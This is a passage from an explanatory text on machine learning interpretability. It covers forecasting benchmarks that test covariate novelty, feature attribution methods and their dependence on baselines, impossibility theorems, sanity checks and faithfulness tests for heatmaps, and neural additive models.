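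The history in each task contains one to 64 events. In an event, one to five covariates move away from their normal values for 32 to 512 time steps and the target responds. The model receives this history and the covariates' future values, and has to forecast the target during one more event. This event is either a *Replay*, in which the covariates repeat the values of a past event, or *Novel*, in which they go well beyond any past value. Events in the history multiply a covariate by at most 8, and a Novel event typically uses a multiple 5 to 12 higher than the largest in the history. The team dropped tasks in which any event moved the target by less than 10% on average, which left 37,665 of 40,000.

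One of the formulas makes heating demand proportional to the heating rate raised to the power 1.5. If normal demand is 1 and past events multiplied the rate by 2, 4 and 8, demand rose to 2.8, 8 and 22.6. The table compares two simple forecasters. Their skill is now measured against a forecast that repeats the last value, as in WhatIf-Bench.

| | Replay, rate × 8 | Skill | Novel, rate × 15 | Skill |
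|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 22.6 | | 58.1 | |
| Straight line fitted to the four past levels | 22.0 | 97% | 44.0 | 75% |
| Copy of the most similar past event | 22.6 | 100% | 22.6 | 38% |

A model can forecast the Replay future perfectly by copying from the past, so a high Replay score is no evidence that it has learned an effect. A moderate Novel score isn't conclusive either, because copying the largest past event moves the forecast in the right direction.

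On the full benchmark, every model had a skill between 48% and 85% on Replay futures and between −7% and 50% on Novel futures. The table shows five of the models. TS-ICL is a forecasting foundation model, and XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Replay | Novel | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% | 41.7 |
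| TS-ICL | 80.4% | 23.6% | 56.8 |
| XGBoost | 65.0% | 6.7% | 58.3 |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% | 55.7 |

Linear regression ended lowest, below the forecast that ignores covariates, but XGBoost fell the most. XGBoost's decision trees give the same prediction for every value beyond the largest one in their training data, so they can't extend a trend. Linear regression can, but it is inaccurate when the true effect is curved. These regressions also used only the covariates at each time step, not the target's past values. When the team added recent target values and chose the best settings with hindsight, XGBoost still reached only 15.8% on Novel futures.

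The two general-purpose language models came first overall, although they weren't built for forecasting. They received the numbers as text, with placeholder names for the variables, so they couldn't use what they knew about power grids or traffic. Their ranking doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who tested much older language models as components inside forecasters. Forecasting this way is also slow, with Claude Opus 4.8 taking about 270 seconds per series, compared with 0.04 seconds for t0-gamma, the best specialised model overall. Another specialised model, TimesFM-3, was about level with Gemini on Novel futures, at 42%.

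The number of covariates had little effect on skill for Replay futures but a large effect for Novel futures. With one covariate, both language models had a Novel skill of 75%. With five changing together, Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%, and linear regression fell to −50%. Some of these tasks have no determinate answer, because if five covariates have changed together only once, the history can't show how much each contributed.

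More past events therefore make the test fairer. When the number of past events increased from one to 64, Novel skill rose from 24% to 58% for Claude and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2. Replay skill hardly changed for most models, because one past event is enough to forecast its own repetition. On the traffic tasks, linear regression's Replay skill fell from 80% to 5% with more events. Ashok and colleagues think this is because a line can fit a few past values closely, but not many. Its high score with few events reflected a close fit to those events rather than a correct estimate of the effect.

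How much performance falls from Replay to Novel depends on the baseline. When the baseline is linear regression instead of the last value, the fall mostly disappears for the specialised models other than TS-ICL, because linear regression does so badly on Novel futures, but it remains for the language models. Some of the formulas also make Novel futures extremely hard to predict. In one traffic formula, multiplying a covariate by 8 adds about 13,000 to the measure of lost time, and multiplying it by 15 adds about 29 million. Even an unrealistic formula can test whether a model can infer a relationship, but a forecaster that fails to extend this curve might do better on real traffic.

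The benchmark is also easier than real forecasting because every covariate affects the target, and the effects contain no noise and never reverse direction.

### CovNovBench

*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) used less extreme changes and included real data. Its 88,476 series come from a simulator of tumour growth, river gauges in Germany, the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, and a simulated outcome based on real patients' records. It compares each series' future covariates with their past and distinguishes three kinds of novelty: a numeric covariate leaves its past range, a patient switches to a new treatment, or a patient starts treatment for the first time.

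The table gives the lowest and highest average error among six foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, that were tested without further training. An error of 1 is about the size of the target's typical past change from one time step to the next.

| Data | Nothing new | Number outside past range | Switch to a new treatment | First treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 0.53–1.06 | 0.68–1.29 | 1.80–2.16 | 23.1–30.8 |
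| River flow | 1.06–1.53 | 1.90–3.07 (moderate), 5.41–9.56 (extreme) | – | – |
| Blood pressure | 0.53–1.06 | – | 0.65–1.23 | 0.82–1.42 |
| Simulated outcome | 1.14–1.69 | – | 1.27–1.69 | 2.55–2.88 |

In 52 of 54 comparisons of the same model on the same data, the error was higher with something new. No model was always best. Pan and colleagues ran each test once and report no margins of error, but the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance in a single run.

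The causes differ between the columns. Tumour doses just outside the past range raised the error by 20–30%, which suggests that the models can handle values slightly beyond those in the history. The river results are harder to interpret because the same heavy rain can raise the flow both upstream and downstream. Unusual upstream values therefore tend to occur during floods, when any forecast is harder. The error measure also compares floods with calmer weeks, when the flow changes less.

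The history before a first treatment contains no information about its effect. In a regression, the treatment's column would hold only zeros, so any coefficient would fit equally well. When a tumour patient's treatment changed, four of the six models predicted the direction of the tumour's next change correctly only 21–27% of the time, worse than guessing. They had probably extrapolated the untreated tumour's growth. This failure doesn't show that the models are bad at learning effects, because they had only numbers, which contained no effect to learn. A doctor would know that radiotherapy shrinks tumours, and Pan and colleagues suggest giving models a description of each treatment or data from patients who have already had it.

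### Learned effects and similar episodes

The best forecasters do more than match similar episodes. With a single covariate, the language models had a skill of 75% on Novel futures, twice what copying achieves in the heating example, and even the tuned XGBoost model, which can't extend a trend, was far behind them overall. But a model that had learned the effects should do about as well on Novel futures as on Replay ones once the history contains enough events, and with 64 events Claude's skill was still only 58%. Most likely, these models extend a simple trend from past events and often misjudge the size of the effect, especially when several covariates change together.

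A planner therefore can't rely on a model's accuracy in ordinary summers to predict demand at 45°C in a city that has never passed 40°C. The regression has the same weakness, because 50 megawatts per degree may not hold at 45°C. But an engineer who knows that air conditioners reach full power at 42°C can read that coefficient and change the equation. With a foundation model, the engineer can compare forecasts for different temperatures but has no coefficient to correct.

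## Can attribution methods show which inputs drove a prediction?

Unlike a foundation model, the demand regression gives an engineer a number for temperature, 50 megawatts per degree. Attribution methods try to supply such numbers after training by giving each input element a score, or *attribution*, for its contribution to one prediction. A heatmap displays these scores for an image. Attribution methods work on almost any network because the scores are based on how the output responds to the input, whereas attention weights exist only in attention layers.

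### Five methods on one small function

Take the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change in one input. Here the gradient is (3, 2), so raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.3, three times the change in *x*₁.

*Occlusion* replaces one input, or one patch of an image, with its value in a reference input, the *baseline*, and records how far the output falls. If a model multiplies two inputs to get 6 and the baseline is (0, 0), replacing either input makes the output zero, so each input scores 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each input gets credit for the whole product.

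*LIME* makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results. It minimises

Σ π(**z**) · (*f*(**x** altered by **z**) − *g*(**z**))² + Ω(*g*)

where **z** records which parts of a copy are original (1) and which come from the baseline (0), π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps *g* simple. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. Our function has only four such copies. With equal weights, no penalty and a baseline of (0, 0), the best fit is *g* = −1.5 + 3*z*₁ + 3*z*₂, so the scores are (3, 3), although *g* gives 4.5 for the original input instead of 6. Another version of LIME adds random noise to the numbers instead of switching them off. Its scores here are (3, 2), the same as the gradient.

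*Shapley values* come from a 1953 proposal for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and averages the change that each input causes over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over all groups of inputs that leave out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their real values. In our example, whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 6. Each comes second in half the orders, so the scores are (3, 3). An exact calculation needs 2*ᵈ* outputs, about a million for 20 inputs. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates the values from samples. For images, it usually switches pixels in blocks.

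*Integrated Gradients* moves in a straight line from the baseline **x**′ to the input and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (**x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′)) dα

The points on the line from (0, 0) are (2α, 3α). The gradient for *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, *x*₁ doesn't change, so its score is 0. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2 along the whole line, so its score is 6.

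| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Occlusion | (6, 6) | (0, 6) |
| LIME, inputs switched on and off | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |

None of these answers is wrong. The first column of baseline scores accounts for the difference between the output of 6 and the output of 0 when both inputs are zero. The second accounts for the change in output when *x*₂ rises from 0 to 3 with *x*₁ fixed at 2. The last two methods agree here but often differ. For *x*₁²*x*₂ at the same input, with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (6, 6) and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4).

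*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function to argue that every such score depends on choices the user rarely sees. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What counts as an absent pixel, word or hour

No pixel value means "absent", so many implementations use black as the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, and a crow's feathers can't show up in the heatmap however much the network relies on them. An average grey image has the same problem with grey pixels. A blurred copy keeps the colours and rough shapes, so the scores leave out most of their contribution. Some methods average the scores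 over many training photographs used as baselines, which means running the network on blends of the input and another picture.

A word enters a network as a vector, and its attribution score is usually the sum of the scores for the numbers in that vector. The baseline can be a vector of zeros or the vector of a padding token, or the method can delete the word. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, but deleting a verb leaves a broken sentence, which may change the output just because such sentences were rare in the training data. Integrated Gradients also needs gradients at points between the vectors for "good" and the padding token, and these points don't correspond to any word.

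For a time series, a baseline of zero may be an extreme value. Zero electricity demand, for example, would mean a blackout. The choice of baseline also changes the scores. In the demand regression, a temperature of 30°C contributes 1,500 megawatts compared with a baseline of 0°C, but 250 megawatts compared with 25°C. If the engineer had recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit, a baseline of zero would mean about −18°C and the contribution would be about 2,390 megawatts, although the forecasts would be identical. A more useful baseline might be the inputs from the same hour a week earlier. The scores would then show why today's forecast differs from the one the model would make from those earlier inputs.

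When inputs are correlated, SHAP scores also depend on how the method fills in absent inputs. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, which is always an exact copy of *x*₁. If SHAP replaces absent inputs independently of the rest, *x*₁ gets all the credit, but the method has to run the model on cases where the two differ, which never occur. If SHAP uses values that fit the inputs present, the cases are realistic, but knowing *x*₂ then reveals *x*₁, so each gets half the credit. A reader of these scores would wrongly conclude that the model uses *x*₂. Researchers disagree about which version to prefer, according to Sarpong and Commey.

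Some attribution methods, such as the gradient, don't use a baseline, but without one a method's scores can't always add up to the model's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a constant function. If a model always outputs 5, no input affects the output, so every score should be zero and the scores can't add up to 5. With a baseline, the scores can instead add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline, which is zero here.

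### Completeness, linearity and an impossibility theorem

That requirement is called *completeness*: the scores must add up to *f*(**x**) minus the output for the baseline, or minus the average output if there are several baselines. *Linearity* concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must then get the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and many users trust them for that reason. For a model that is such a sum, the two properties determine the scores completely:

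φⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *f*ⱼ over the baseline

The score depends on the function's value at the input and at the baseline, not on how the output would respond to a small change in *x*ⱼ.

The function *f*(*x*) = 10*x*(1 − *x*) is zero at both the input *x* = 1 and the baseline *x* = 0, so completeness requires an attribution of zero. Yet its slope at *x* = 1 is −10, and raising *x* to 1.1 lowers the output to −1.1. The function 10*x*(*x* − 1) also gets an attribution of zero, although its slope there is +10.

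The small exclusive-or network behaves similarly. At (1, 1) its output is 0, the same as at the baseline (0, 0), and the two inputs play identical roles, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0, 0). But switching off either input alone changes the output to 1, which occlusion detects with scores of (−1, −1).

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They imagine a user who wants to know how the output behaves when input *j* moves by up to δ from its present value, and who has to choose between two descriptions, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability of a right answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the probability when the second is true,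 each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can move beyond the δ-neighbourhood and that the baseline puts some weight there. A baseline taken from the training data does so if at least one training case lies there. The theorem also assumes that the family of models includes functions that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and consist of two straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

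The proof uses models that depend only on *x*, again at *x* = 1 with a baseline of 0. One model rises near *x* = 1, another falls there, and both output 0 at *x* = 1. Without changing either model near *x* = 1, we can make both output −5 at the baseline. Both then have an attribution of 5, and we could produce any other number in the same way. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If it outputs "falls" with probability *p*, it is right about the falling model with probability *p* and about the rising one with probability 1 − *p*, which add up to 1.

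The theorem shows that satisfying both of its requirements doesn't make a method informative. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does contain a proof of that kind, which is machine-checked and shows that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument rests on the Rashomon effect, which is that equally good models can rely on different inputs. If one good model relies on urea and an equally good one on creatinine, a faithful ranking must either change from one model to the other, which makes it unstable, or leave the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

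The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers every model a network could represent, including ones that training might never produce, so it doesn't settle how attributions perform on ordinary networks. The researchers give two kinds of further evidence. One is a calculation for the simple functions *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there between a quarter and half of the time.

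The other is an experiment with networks trained on five tables and three image collections. The team changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it varied more than it did for most inputs. Attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image result matters less, because the team tested single pixels, while people use heatmaps to find larger features such as a paw or a copyright tag.

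### What the theorem leaves standing

Linear models avoid this problem because their behaviour far from the input determines their behaviour near it. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients scores each input by multiplying its coefficient by its difference from the baseline, so a reader can recover the coefficient whenever that difference isn't zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is also reliable for very small changes. In a small enough neighbourhood, it always distinguishes an input to which the output is sensitive from one to which it isn't. Complete and linear methods still fail at this because they depend on a distant baseline. But the gradient's guarantee doesn't hold outside that neighbourhood. In the example above, the slope of −10 at *x* = 1 doesn't show that the function is rising at *x* = 0.3.

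The most useful exception is to query the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether the output depends on a watermark can change the watermark and look. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when an input moves by up to 5%. For one input, their formula implies that five random changes detect such an effect with a probability of 92%:

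1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)⁵ = 0.92

For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, it takes an estimated 20,000 or so changes to have a probability of over 90% of detecting whether the network depends on it. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because in the worst case the network responds only to one rare combination of values. No one could check 150,528 inputs for every possible dependence in this way. Testing only whether a particular network changes its answer when a particular watermark is removed takes far less work, with one edited copy of each test picture.

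### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

Nobody knows which pixels a network really used, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly, by checking whether they depend on things they should, such as the network's learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a very different heatmap once the learned weights are gone.

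Gradients passed this test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of the regions that support a category. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network, failed. It produces crisp outlines that many people find convincing, but its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training.

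For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores dropped to about zero as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the scores' signs, as is common when displaying them, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input. A handwritten digit on a black background has nonzero pixels only in the digit, so with a black baseline every heatmap of it shows the digit, whatever the network computes.

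A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. They memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, so they had learned nothing general about digits. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Passing these tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, not that the heatmap is right. The failures can also be disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, and their heatmaps highlighted that object. When a picture contains a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the bird's edges, so similar heatmaps are weaker evidence against a method than they first appear.

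### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to judge a heatmap is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the accuracy falls. But a photograph with many pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, which can itself lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

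Their test, *remove and retrain*, therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test pictures and trains new networks from scratch. If an attribution method finds the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. They ran the test on 18 attribution methods and three image collections, at several levels of removal, training five networks each time.

For gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, the new networks did better than those trained on pictures with random pixels removed, so the pixels these methods picked were less useful than random ones. The methods were also no better than an edge filter that ignores the network. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, were far better than random selection at picking useful pixels. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while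 VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was no improvement. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the heatmap describes the original network and the test measures a new one. In the two-signal model with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the shortcut supplies 90% of the output, so a correct attribution ranks it first. If we remove the shortcut and retrain, the new model learns to use the core signal and is still right every time. The test would count this against the attribution, even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. Remove and retrain measures where the information is in the data, which is useful for many purposes, but it can't show which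 of two equally good signals the original network used.

The test also favours some heatmaps because of their texture. A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing head, so removing the solid areas marked by a smooth heatmap lowers accuracy more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), researchers suspected the same bias and smoothed their own method's heatmaps, which raised its results to match those of the best methods. Integrated Gradients again did badly on the small CIFAR-10 photographs they used, where accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

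### Finding the hour but not the variable

Researchers who generate artificial data can decide in advance where the useful information is. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets of random time series, each series a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. They marked certain cells of the grid, typically by adding 1 for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. They then trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks to tell the classes apart, and applied ten attribution methods to those with over 95% accuracy.

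The methods often found the right time steps, but within a step they gave high scores to nearly all the variables. Suppose five of the 50 variables carry information at noon. A heatmap that highlights all 50 has 100% recall, because it includes all five informative variables, but only 10% precision, because the other 45 carry no information. An engineer could tell from this heatmap that noon mattered to the forecast, but not whether temperature or past demand was responsible.

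The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of attribution method. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, removing the top-ranked cells of the input grid lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells at random. Convolutional networks that treated the whole grid as an image gave better heatmaps than those built for time series did. Ismail and colleagues also found that removal alone is a poor test of attribution quality, because the methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall.

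Their remedy first masks each time step as a whole and measures how much the heatmap changes. Within the steps that matter, it then masks one variable at a time, and it multiplies the two results to get the final score. This improved the heatmaps substantially for several methods but required many more calculations.

The benchmark's designers acknowledge that a network may need only some of the informative cells, so a heatmap that leaves out the rest may have lower recall even if it correctly shows what the network used. Low precision is stronger evidence that a heatmap is wrong, because the other cells contain only noise and a network with over 95% accuracy can't be relying on them much.

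### Faithfulness scores depend on how inputs are removed

Most current papers evaluate attributions without retraining the model, using two curves. A *deletion curve* tracks the model's output as the test removes inputs one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and it falls quickly if the ranking is good. An *insertion curve* tracks the output as the test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, and it rises quickly if the ranking is good. Papers use the area under each curve to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses. Both tests need replacements for the removed inputs, so the problem of choosing a baseline arises again.

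*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranks over 15 attribution methods by their deletion curves on a ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed markedly depending on whether deleted pixels were replaced with zero, an average, noise or a shuffled patch. The paper also proves that this problem arises in linear models. For example, if the model is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the input is (1, 6), setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 6, so *x*₂ looks more important. But adding the same random amount to either input changes the output three times as much for *x*₁, so *x*₁ looks more important. Replacement with zero therefore favours Integrated Gradients and occlusion, while added noise favours the plain gradient.

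Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but it did so because about 80% of its score came from pictures so incomplete that they resembled nothing in the network's training data. Picard and colleagues also found that replacements that removed more information tended to produce less realistic pictures. The network often confidently assigned a category even to a picture made up entirely of the replacement.

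In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They tested class-specific heatmaps on 116 scans, using four ways of removing patches. Three of these overwrite the patch with a value far below the normal range ("black"), far above it ("white"), or equal to the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the attention calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

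| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three heatmaps clearly beat a random order with attention masking, but with black patches the best one barely did and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A few black patches apparently disrupted the network's predictions so much that their location hardly mattered. A hospital that tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of these heatmaps was useful.

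The top-ranked method also switched between Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, but the difference between them was always well within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the removal method. The evidence that their distance from random changed is much stronger. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it avoids unnatural brightness values, although missing patches may also be unfamiliar input to a transformer that was not trained with them. Some designers train models from the start to handle missing inputs.

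Other researchers report results for several removal methods. *READ* (2026), on video, gives one result with removed regions replaced by the clip's average and another with their tokens left out. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can penalise a method unfairly when its scores lead the test to remove a different amount of information, and corrects for the expected amount. In models of DNA sequences, *Position* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores for most of the DNA-binding proteins tested, but no method was consistently best.

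Some recent methods train directly for the score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce heatmaps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. They prove that if the best set of *n* pixels is always part of the best set of *n* + 1, the ideal ranking gives the best set of every size. Real pictures may break this condition. If the best single patch for recognising a car is a wheel, and the best pair is a headlight and a bumper, no ranking is right for both sizes. Training for the score also carries any fault in the removal method into the heatmap, and a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the heatmap is right. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also trains heatmaps on deletion and insertion, takes the mean of its results over black, average and blurred replacements, so a method can't get the best result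 by working well with only one of them.

When scores conflict, agreement among several methods is not a safe guide to which features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on features computed from the internal values of GPT-2, a small language model, rather than on raw inputs. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method ranked 116 features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But the scores' correlation with the effect of changing each feature was at most 0.28, and they did not reliably predict the direction of that effect. The study's design may explain part of this gap, because the attributions were for a separate classifier that took GPT-2's features as input, while the interventions measured how much higher GPT-2 itself scored "wonderful" than "awful".

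They also tested the attributions on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attributions identified the affected features well, with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. This makes sense because a feature that responded to the deleted word is now mostly inactive, so there is little activation left to score.

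### Faults that heatmaps helped to find

Heatmaps have still led researchers to real faults. They drew attention to the horse classifier's copyright tag, the COVID-19 detectors' markers for left and right, and the logo that CLIP associated with garbage trucks. When researchers altered each of these in the images, the predictions changed.

The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict these successes. In each case the researchers used the heatmap to decide where to look and then queried the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A heatmap used this way can be wrong quite often and still save work, because a set of photographs contains far too many regions and objects to alter one by one. The published cases don't show how often heatmaps point to faults that don't exist. Researchers seldom report these false alarms, but one example is the spurious heatmaps from the model that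 predicted a dislike of refried beans from knee X-rays.

The faults that heatmaps have exposed were also mostly confined to a small area that a person can recognise and edit, such as a tag, a marker or a logo. The plain padding around the aeroplanes was harder to spot, and signals such as fine noise or sharpness are spread over the whole picture. A heatmap can show where a network is sensitive, but not that it is responding to sharpness. A doctor may be reassured to see the lung highlighted, although the network may be responding to how sharply the scanner rendered it.

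## Can a network be built so that its input-output connections stay visible?

Attribution methods estimate the input-output connections of a trained network. A designer can instead leave out most connections before training, so that a person can read the remaining ones. In the strictest designs, each input affects the output separately from all the others, while in the loosest designs, only the last step before the output is a readable sum.

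### One curve for each variable

A neural additive model, which Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, introduced, gives every input its own small network and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the model is

log-odds = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every *f* is a straight line. When *f* can be a curve, training can find the dip in risk around a body temperature of 37°C without anyone first transforming the temperature column. Each *f* takes a single number, so anyone can plot it, and the plots together describe the model completely. A designer who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can remove that term without changing the others.

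Agarwal and colleagues compared the design with other models on four tables of data. The first two columns of results give the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, and the last two give the prediction error.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care | Financial fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
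| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The additive model did about as well as the ordinary network on the first two tables, but its error was 14% higher on house prices and 5% higher on credit scores. The cost comes from effects that depend on two inputs at once. Any additive function of two inputs satisfies

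*f*(1, 1) = *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 1) − *f*(0, 0)

For exclusive-or, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but the correct answer is 0, so no choice of curves can represent exclusive-or. A model of house prices has a milder version of this problem. Its longitude curve jumps near Los Angeles, and the model has to add the same amount for Bishop, a small mountain town at almost the same longitude more than 300 km to the north. The latitude curve can partly correct this, but the correction then applies to every other place at Bishop's latitude.

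The curves describe the model exactly but may not describe the patients accurately. On the intensive-care data, Agarwal and colleagues trained one version with standard units and another with units whose output can change very steeply. The two were about equally accurate, but one had smooth curves and the other had curves full of jumps. The model can also divide an effect between correlated inputs, such as urea and creatinine, in many ways. To reveal such differences, the team trains several copies of the model and plots their curves on the same graph.

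### Effects that can only go one way

A designer may want to allow interactions but rule out particular mistakes, such as a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is the sum, over all active paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. If no weight on any path from asthma is negative, that gradient can't be negative, so asthma can't lower the predicted risk. Training can enforce this by adjusting a number *v* for each of these weights and using *v*² as the weight. The network's other weights can still be negative.

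The guarantee holds for every possible patient, which testing could not establish. But with ReLU, the constraint also means that the curve's slope can only stay the same or increase. If age is constrained this way and the risk score rises by 5 points between ages 60 and 70, it has to rise by at least 5 more between 70 and 80. Nonlinear functions that level off avoid this restriction.

The constraint fixes only the direction of an input's effect. The other inputs can still interact freely, and part of the effect that the constraint rules out for asthma may shift to chronic lung disease. Someone also has to know the right direction in advance. That is often possible for a column in a medical table, but nobody can say whether brightening a particular pixel should make "dog" more likely.

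### From pixels to patches

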